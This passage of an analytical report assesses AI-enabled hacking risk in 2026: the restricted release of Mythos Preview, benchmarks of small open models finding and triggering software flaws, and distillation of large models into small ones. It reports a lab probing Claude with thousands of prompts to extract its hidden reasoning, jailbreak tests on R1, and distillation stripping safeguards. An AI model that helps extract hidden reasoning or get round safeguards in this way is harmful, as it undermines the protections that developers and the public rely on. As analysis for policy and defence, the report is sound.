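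The NCSC's description also suggests the attackers did not need anything like Mythos Preview. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and their tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It let the attackers search exhaustively for weaknesses such as a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that current frameworks are noisy enough to detect easily.

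If so, weaker open models had already made this kind of intrusion possible, and the safeguards on Mythos Preview could not have prevented it. Saxe made a similar argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, before GLM-5.3 existed. He argued that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that can build brilliant exploits matters less than a private assistant that can help with many ordinary tasks without reporting them to anyone. GLM-5.2 could already do that. It also cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

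The evidence supports only the claim that the attacks the NCSC could see in autumn 2026 did not require Mythos Preview's special ability. GLM-5.3 may still have played a part, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and an attacker with new exploits has good reason to keep them secret.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the alarm about Mythos Preview had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, he wrote, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April, he wrote, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected there would have been more security incidents, but thought they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends.

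A run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people called "Black October", came next, followed by the suspected theft from Binance. Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He noted that he is not a security expert.

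His opponents had predicted worse. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, which Lambert finds more reasonable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after Z.ai's announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing models.

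Lambert is right that these were testable predictions and that the most dramatic of them had not come true by the end of October, but his conclusion about April doesn't follow. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. If Mythos had been released openly in April, those flaws would still have been unrepaired. If Glasswing worked, we should expect a fairly calm September, so the calm doesn't show that Glasswing was unnecessary. GLM-5.3 was also probably less dangerous than Mythos Preview.

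A better argument for openness is that an open Mythos would have helped every defender at once, including the many outside Glasswing. Z.ai made this case for GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports it. But defenders have to fix a flaw and get the fix to everyone, and until they do, attackers can target anyone who doesn't have it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. If he is right, releasing Mythos openly in April would have been worse for a while, even if defenders had later caught up.

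Lawfare published a more fatalistic view, that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and governments should therefore concentrate on tightening security. The advice about security is good, but tightening security takes time, which the restricted release provided.

### What the window bought

Defenders had a chance during the 143 days to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before anyone could download a model that builds exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview. They may have had longer for Chrome, since GLM-5.3 had still not broken it in October. Nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented, because that would require knowing how many of the flaws were fixed in time and how many of them attackers would otherwise have found and used.

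The months between the two models did little or nothing to protect organisations from the attacks that the NCSC described. Those attackers used known weaknesses, which organisations could have fixed in any month of 2026 without help from Mythos. The extra time most plausibly helped against attacks that need a new exploit for well-maintained software, which are rarer but can affect a great many people at once.

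Anthropic controlled when the window opened, but Z.ai decided when it closed and could have extended it. Ament and colleagues expected Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early scores suggested that it might be better at this work than GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had built safeguards that held against tampering, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had then arrived on schedule without any, the window would have lasted about ten weeks longer, enough time for ten more weekly Firefox updates.

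## Small open models tested on the bugs that Mythos found

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE reported that much cheaper models could recognise some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. If cheap open models could also do the rest of its work, keeping it off the market gave very little protection.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the test and concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model". Stanislav Fort, who wrote it, is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

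### What AISLE tested

Fort tested eight models on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. One was a 17-year-old memory error in the operating system FreeBSD that could give a stranger on the network full control of a machine. The other was a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. For each flaw, he gave the models the code that contained it and some explanation of the code's context, then asked them to assess it in a single request, without tools. The OpenBSD prompt also hinted at where the problem lay.

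After a reader noticed that one model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, Fort ran most of the models on that code as well, usually three times each.

| Model | Parameters | Recognised FreeBSD flaw | Grade on OpenBSD flaw | Called repaired FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | Yes | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | not given | Yes | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Yes | B+ | 0 of 1 |
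| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Yes | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not given | Yes | C+ | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | Yes | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | Yes | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Yes | F | 2 of 3 |

The score of eight out of eight on FreeBSD is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored the same. The models did describe the real error, so they were not just guessing. But most of them could not tell the broken code from the repaired code, and in the 19 runs on repaired code, the models wrongly reported a flaw 13 times.

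Only gpt-oss-120b produced a full explanation of the OpenBSD flaw. Fort describes it as having 5.1 billion active parameters, but storing all 120 billion takes about 60 gigabytes even at half a byte each, too much for an ordinary consumer graphics card. Of the models in the table, only gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B could fit on such a card in compressed form, and none of them identified the whole flaw. Qwen3 32B described the code as "robust".

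### Recognising, finding and exploiting a flaw

The main objection to AISLE's test is that the models were given short passages of code that someone else had already picked out, so they only had to recognise the flaw. Finding a flaw requires searching a program that may have millions of lines, without knowing whether the program contains one. Exploiting a flaw requires building an attack that works on a real machine despite its defences.

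Fort says that he tested the first of these, and he calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan. He also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible outlines, but nobody built or ran an attack, and none of the models proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get around the main obstacle.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the choice of passage mattered. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, used the same two flaws to test three leading closed models and two that it classes as open-source. Each model had eight attempts, first with the whole file and then with only the function that contained the flaw.

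When given the whole file, the models put the right function first in one of 40 attempts on OpenBSD and two of 40 on FreeBSD. When given only the FreeBSD function, the three closed models recognised the flaw in all 24 attempts and Qwen 3.6-plus in seven of eight. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, an essay by a penetration tester, says the models still mostly failed at this easier task, but Semgrep's own figures for FreeBSD show otherwise.

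Even the whole-file version was far easier than a real search, because Semgrep had already selected the file. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still failed it, so the difficulty was not limited to small models.

### How false alarms add up

Searching is hard partly because nearly all code is free of serious flaws, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a program has 20,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the other files. About 200 of its reports would be false alarms, and only 9, or about 4%, would be real.

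Now add a second check that throws out 95% of the false alarms and loses one true report.

| | Model alone | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 9 | 8 |
| False alarms | 200 | 10 |
| Share of reports that are real | 4% | 44% |
| Time to read them all, at 30 minutes each | 105 hours | 9 hours |
| Reports read, on average, to reach the first real one | 21 | 2 |

The last row matters for misuse because an attacker may need only one flaw and can stop after about 21 reports, or ten hours of reading, while a defender has to go through all 209 reports to fix the nine flaws. False alarms therefore hold back attackers less than defenders, though an attacker still has to turn the flaw into an attack.

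A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. At the rate in AISLE's test on repaired code, 13 in 19, the model would raise nearly 13,700 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary files, because the repaired function closely resembled a vulnerable one and the prompt invited models to look for flaws.

Running a weak model several times catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. If the runs are independent, a model that spots a flaw in a third of its runs will spot it at least once in three runs about 70% of the time. Three runs would also raise a 1% false-alarm rate to nearly 3%.

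Mythos Preview's own rate is unknown. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that without knowing the rate in the model's unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's showcased examples are typical. The complaint is fair, although Bruce Schneier advises AISLE, according to the penetration tester's essay.

### Letting a harness search and check

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple AISLE scanner that goes through a program file by file. For each file, a cheap model writes a security briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Because the scanner covers every file, the model never has to decide where to look.

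Fort tried this on the complete file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw. The model gpt-oss-20b found the flaw in two runs out of three. It also passed on the repaired version in all three runs, after failing all three without the scanner. Some of that improvement may come from easier scoring, since a model now passed on the repaired file if it did not report that particular flaw, whatever else it reported. Qwen3 32B found the flaw in one run out of three.

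He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner's checks. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old that FreeBSD had not yet rated for severity. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100.

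A cheap model can find new flaws in important software without a person choosing which code it examines. But the model that scanned the kernel was GPT-5.4-nano, a small hosted model from OpenAI. AISLE ran open models only on files already known to contain a flaw, and those models found the 26-year-old error in most attempts. Fort does not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, and says the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found with its full system. The scanner also found a modest number of flaws. By comparison, Firefox fixed 271 security flaws attributable to Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to the penetration tester's essay.

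APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) also argues that the ability to find flaws lies in the harness and not only in restricted models like Mythos Preview. Its author built workflows for finding flaws using IronCurtain, his own open-source framework.

The harness also made a large difference to small models in other tests. *AgenticVulHunter* (2026) raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-30B, running locally, from 11.8% to 18.4% on a test of reviewing code for security flaws. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers general computer tasks, Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 with one harness and 25.0 with another.

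*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Four models searched a real program whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised reports of them. Each model worked first with a minimal prompt and then with detailed instructions and a map of how the program's parts connect.

| Model | Flaws found, minimal prompt | Flaws found, detailed prompt and map |
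|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (small, open) | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (larger, open) | 30.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (low-cost) | 72.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (leading closed model) | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The figures are averages of two runs. The better harness nearly doubled the number of flaws Gemma found but did not increase the number GPT-5.5 found. More help was not always better, since GLM-5.1 found 71.5 flaws with the detailed instructions alone, many more than when it also had the map.

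Even with its best harness, Gemma found less than a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5. The model still matters a great deal, so Fort's claim that it is the "system, not the model" is overstated.

### Small models in autumn 2026

The same study shows how much a newer small model can change the result. Galea Curmi and Wilde used the same detailed instructions for 24 combinations of model and software. Their harness first picked out about 150 suspicious files. Each model then searched those files and rechecked its own reports before a separate review.

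| Model | Confirmed flaws per run | False or unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 96.0 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.0 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 54.0 | 33.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.0 | 20.8% |

Qwen 3.8 27B, small enough to run on one graphics card, found as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol and far more than Qwen 3.7 Max, an earlier and presumably much larger model. It found more than four times as many as Gemma, a model of about the same size. Gemma's users would have gained more by switching to the newer Qwen 3.8 27B than by using any harness in the study.

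The test covered one program, a gateway for AI services. Many of the program's flaws concerned permissions and weak restrictions, unlike the memory errors in FreeBSD and OpenBSD. The test did not include Mythos Preview.

Rankings change with the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* placed Mythos 15th of 17 at spotting one kind of access-control error, behind an open-weight model. Semgrep notes that the comparison was uneven because it graded Mythos by a different method and had Mythos look for many kinds of flaw at once.

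Small models do much worse when they aren't told where to look. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models a general description of a type of weakness and up to 15 commands for searching a whole software project. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it rewards naming the right files and penalises naming wrong ones. GPT-5.5 did best with 0.229. Qwen3.5-27B, two releases older than the Qwen in the table above, scored 0.091, and no general model under 10 billion parameters scored above 0.043.

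Antares-3B, a model with only 3 billion parameters, scored 0.223 after being trained specifically for this task. But on projects whose developers had already fixed the flaw, it still reported vulnerable files 97% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5 and 25% for Qwen3.5-27B. Some of those reports could concern other, real flaws. *Antares* (2026), which introduces the model, acknowledges that the model also struggles with large projects and with flaws spread across many files.

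### From a known flaw to a crash

Producing an input that triggers a flaw and crashes the program is a step between finding the flaw and exploiting it. The crash proves that the flaw is real, so a harness that can test inputs can also filter out false alarms.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on this step in November. The models ran on one graphics card and attempted ten tasks from CyberGym. For each task, the model received the source code and a description of the flaw.

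Even the 4-billion-parameter model solved most of the six easier tasks, but two of those accepted almost any input. The four harder tasks separated the models more clearly:

| Model | Hard runs solved, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, compressed | 8 |

The compressed Qwen3.8 beat the full version partly because it ran faster. The full version reached the two-hour limit in seven of its 12 runs. The researchers used a card with 96 gigabytes of memory, more than most people own, but the compressed model takes up 27 gigabytes. A more heavily compressed version of the older Qwen3.5 27B took up 14 gigabytes and solved about as many tasks overall as its full version.

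In almost every run the researchers examined, including failures, the model correctly identified the function and the problem. The failed runs failed because the model could not construct the input precisely enough. One run submitted 243 files with the same mistake in the first byte, so the program rejected every one before reaching the flaw. A harness that reported why the program had rejected a file might have prevented this, and García-Carrasco and colleagues think better feedback is as likely to bring the next improvement as a larger model.

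Small open models have nevertheless improved a lot. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited most of a set of recently disclosed flaws, while the eight open models tested exploited none.

### What still needs a large model

By autumn 2026, the best small models could recognise many flaws in a passage of code chosen for them, find new flaws once a harness had narrowed the search, and trigger some known ones. An attacker can do all of this on a private computer, and safeguards on newer models cannot prevent this. Every model still had difficulty searching a large, unfamiliar program with little guidance, and general-purpose small models were much worse at it than GPT-5.5.

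The evidence for large models is strongest in exploitation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on part of Chrome. GLM-5.3 scored higher with 753 billion parameters, so size alone does not decide the result, but both models are more than 25 times as large as Qwen 3.8 27B. Crashing a program also falls far short of taking control of it, and none of the small-model tests described here required a working attack on a defended system.

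*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence, finds that open-weight models of any size had caught up with closed ones in how independently they could discover flaws and prove them real. Finding flaws has become much cheaper, and public records examined in the review show that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably changed so far.

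Against an attacker limited to one graphics card, safeguards on larger models therefore still matter most for preventing the development of exploits for well-defended software. That protection may not last, because on the hard crash tasks, 27-billion-parameter models went from succeeding in one of 12 runs to eight of 12 within three releases.

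## DeepSeek-R1 and the copying of reasoning into small models

Small open models improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, partly because developers learned to train them on text generated by larger models. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, but DeepSeek also published six much smaller models that it had trained on R1's output.

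### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version. The company gathered problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each one several times with its reasoning written out. It discarded attempts that reached a wrong answer or were hard to read, for instance because they mixed languages. It then trained each student to reproduce the rest. If the teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of eight, the student is trained on only those three, so its training data is better than the teacher's average work.

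The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. For each example, training tries to make this quantity, called the cross-entropy, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

- θ stands for the student's parameters, which are all that training changes.
- x is the problem.
- y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's response, first the reasoning and then the answer. yₜ is the token at position t.
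- p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, after reading the problem and the response so far.
- Σₜ adds up the logarithms over the whole response. The minus sign makes the total positive, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a teacher's response, the loss is about 1.02. If training raises those probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.26, and the student is now much more likely to reproduce the response.

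The formula uses only the teacher's text, not its parameters, so anyone who can query a hosted model can collect training data from it unless the company hides the reasoning or blocks the account.

### The six small models

DeepSeek's student models were existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which it trained on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 395,000 examples were about mathematics, 211,000 about programming, and only 10,000 about science. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.03% of what DeepSeek had used for the initial training of R1's base model. Generating them took about $10,000 worth of computing.

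| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Easier maths (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
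| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student, which could run on an ordinary laptop, beat GPT-4o at both kinds of mathematics. This comparison somewhat favors the student, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

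Guo and colleagues report that the students also beat the ordinary versions of the same models, but give no scores for the ordinary versions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *s1* that the ordinary Qwen 32B solved 26.7% of the AIME problems. After distillation from R1, the same base model solved 72.6%.

The second-to-last row of the table shows a test of whether a small model needs a teacher. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems by itself, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek trained Qwen 32B this way for more than 10,000 steps, and it still scored almost 26 points below the distilled version on AIME. Early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did better, reaching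 22.3%, but the distilled model of that size reached 55.5%.

The comparison was unequal because the distilled student benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already carried out on a model about 20 times its size. That training cost money, but once a teacher exists, copying from it is cheap, and anyone who wants a capable small model can start there. No student matched R1 on any of these tests, but DeepSeek left out a further round of reinforcement learning that it expected would have improved the students substantially.

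### A thousand examples

Within weeks of R1's release, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a student model can learn from far less data. They selected 1,000 problems, collected written reasoning for them from a Google model, and trained the ordinary Qwen 32B on the results for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to about 57% when the software made it reason for longer.

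A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics. Qwen had probably already learned the mathematics, and the examples trained it to use that mathematics better, by working at length, checking its steps and going back when something looked wrong. DeepSeek's results also suggest this. R1's base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of its training, while an early version of R1, trained on only a few thousand worked examples, scored 59%.

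By late 2026, small reasoning models could do much more than competition mathematics. Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on one graphics card, found as many software flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any size within a year. However, small models still fall short mainly in knowledge, which general benchmarks like those behind such findings can hide.

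### What a small model cannot hold

The distilled models stayed much closer to R1 on the easier mathematics test than on the science test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model achieved 86% of R1's score on that mathematics test. On the science test, it scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 25% expected from guessing among four options. It also fell far behind R1 on competition mathematics, so weaker reasoning probably explains part of the gap in science. But science questions also require the model to have learned the relevant facts.

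A model can store only a limited amount of factual information. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies to measure exactly how much each model learned. The models stored about two bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, and GLM-5.3 could hold about 28 times as much as Qwen 3.8 27B. Reaching two bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored about half as much. Rare facts are therefore harder to store, because they appear only a few times in ordinary training data and share the limited space with everything else the model learns.

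The effect also appears in hosted models. OpenAI's o1-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of its reasoning model o1, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. Guo and colleagues compare the scores of both models with those of R1 and GPT-4o.

| Test | o1-mini | o1 | R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 63.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 9.3% |
| Obscure facts from memory (SimpleQA) | 7.0% | 47.0% | 30.1% | 38.2% |
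| Questions about long documents (FRAMES) | 76.9% | not given | 82.5% | 80.5% |

o1-mini was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and not very far behind o1. It did terribly on obscure facts, scoring 31 points below GPT-4o, but was less than 4 points behind on a test of reading long documents. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that document search can make up for a good deal of missing knowledge.

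Search helps only if the user or the model knows what to look for, the answer exists in writing, and the model makes good use of what it finds. Czybik and colleagues' small models, for example, wrote worse phishing emails when they had long profiles to work from. An attacker who needs one published fact can probably get by with a small model and a search engine, but a larger model would be more useful to one who needs to combine many obscure facts without knowing in advance which ones matter.

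The capacity limit also restricts how many subjects a model can know well, but it is much weaker for a model that specializes in one. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of two bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could easily hold ten thousand scientific papers of 50 kilobytes each, which come to only half a gigabyte of text. The model might not be able to use that knowledge, however. Gopal and colleagues trained a much larger model on virology papers and noticed no difference.

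### What distillation transfers for misuse

Distillation should help most with misuse that depends on reasoning and code. Software can check whether a program runs or an input causes a crash, so a developer can keep only the teacher model's successful outputs, as DeepSeek did with mathematics. Distillation therefore seems likely to improve small models more at hacking than at other kinds of misuse.

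In biology, no program can confirm that a laboratory procedure would work, and much of what a novice lacks is detailed knowledge. Only about 1% of DeepSeek's examples were about science. The small models of 2025 may have learned from R1 to work through hard problems at length, but they did not acquire its knowledge. Copying R1's reasoning adds little to bulk phishing or propaganda articles, because small models could already write them. It may help more with long conversations with a victim, since small models used to do worse at these and a teacher model can supply examples of how to respond to doubts.

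These predictions may be too optimistic, because reasoning skills learned in one subject can carry over to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that training a weaker model on outputs from a safeguarded one can increase the weaker model's hazardous abilities in biology and hacking, even when those outputs contain little about either subject. If that is right, a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a hosted model does not stop people from using its other outputs to make undefended models more dangerous.

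According to Anthropic, a small model that learns a teacher model's abilities does not also learn its safeguards. R1 itself had few safeguards. When DeepSeek tested it with prompts designed to defeat them, 85.9% of its answers were unsafe. The figure was 4.3% with a separate filtering system, but that system is not included when the model is downloaded.

### The accusations of 2026

Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but American companies object to competitors using it to copy their models without permission. *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of "Free-Riding" on US AI Innovation Through Model Distillation* (2026) describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was extracting data from OpenAI's models by disguised means.

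Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, and had attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese laboratories.

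U.S. agencies also accused Chinese firms of distillation in a joint advisory of 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at first said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

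Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that somebody collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. Anthropic says that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests to find wordings that would reveal Claude's hidden reasoning, then scaled up its use of the few that worked, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

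The counts for individual companies are less certain. The accounts mostly belonged to resellers who serve many customers, and some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its attributions.

The replies have mostly not addressed whether the companies used fake accounts to copy Claude. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. Commentators have instead made reasonable points about motives and consistency. The Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations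 an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. A commentary from Fudan University attributes the American campaign to unease about Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Whether GLM-5.2 is a copy

The evidence about GLM-5.2 comes instead from the model's behaviour. Axios reported that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, states flatly that Z.ai distilled it from Claude. Part of his evidence is that GLM-5.2 has a strong tendency to identify itself as Claude. He also notes that it did worse on benchmarks that are harder for developers to target.

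A model that calls itself Claude has almost certainly learned from text that Claude wrote, but its developer may not have collected that text deliberately, because chatbot answers are common on the web. Guo and colleagues found many answers by OpenAI's models in the web pages they had used to train R1's base model, and say they did not add any on purpose. Uneven benchmark results are even weaker evidence of distillation, since a developer can also produce them by training the model for the tests. Distillation is a plausible explanation for GLM-5.2's behaviour, and perhaps the most likely one, but these signs do not show how much of its ability came from Claude.

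A widely copied social media post accepts that Z.ai distilled both models but denies that distillation explains the result. According to Backlist's *There’s a big misconception about how GLM 5.2 was trained*, distillation solved only the "cold start" problem. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and copied examples can make a weak model able to produce them. On this account, the rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

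The post offers no measurements, but R1's development shows that a cold start can help a lot. A cold start of a few thousand examples raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59%, and the reinforcement learning that followed added 15 points. However, DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without any worked examples, and it reached 77.9% through reinforcement learning alone. Copied examples may therefore shorten a large model's training without being necessary to it.

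### How much of the progress was copied

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models. It uses this claim to defend export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported, so it has a stake in the conclusion. Nathan Lambert disagrees in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He thinks that distillation helps Chinese companies score well on benchmarks but is "not a panacea", and that restricting it would not decide how open and closed models compare. He credits talent and sufficient computing power for much of their success.

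The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few compared with the 800,000 examples in its own training set, but Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from a thousand examples. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges may include a lot of ordinary programming work, since Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. EconoTimes points out that none of the disclosures measures distillation's contribution.

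R1-Zero is the best evidence that Chinese developers can train reasoning models without copying. To address the objection that its base model had already read plenty of chatbot reasoning on the web, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. This shows that a model can learn to reason this way without a reasoning model to copy, though 22.3% is far below R1's score.

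Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that he expected distillation to save time, but it doesn't show how much time, because ByteDance differs from its competitors in many other ways.

GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits is harder to explain by copying. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and beat Claude Opus 4.8 in the Japanese tests. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to longer and more varied post-training. Copying Opus 4.8 could have given Z.ai a better starting point, but not skill that Opus 4.8 lacked, so most of the final improvement probably came from practice.

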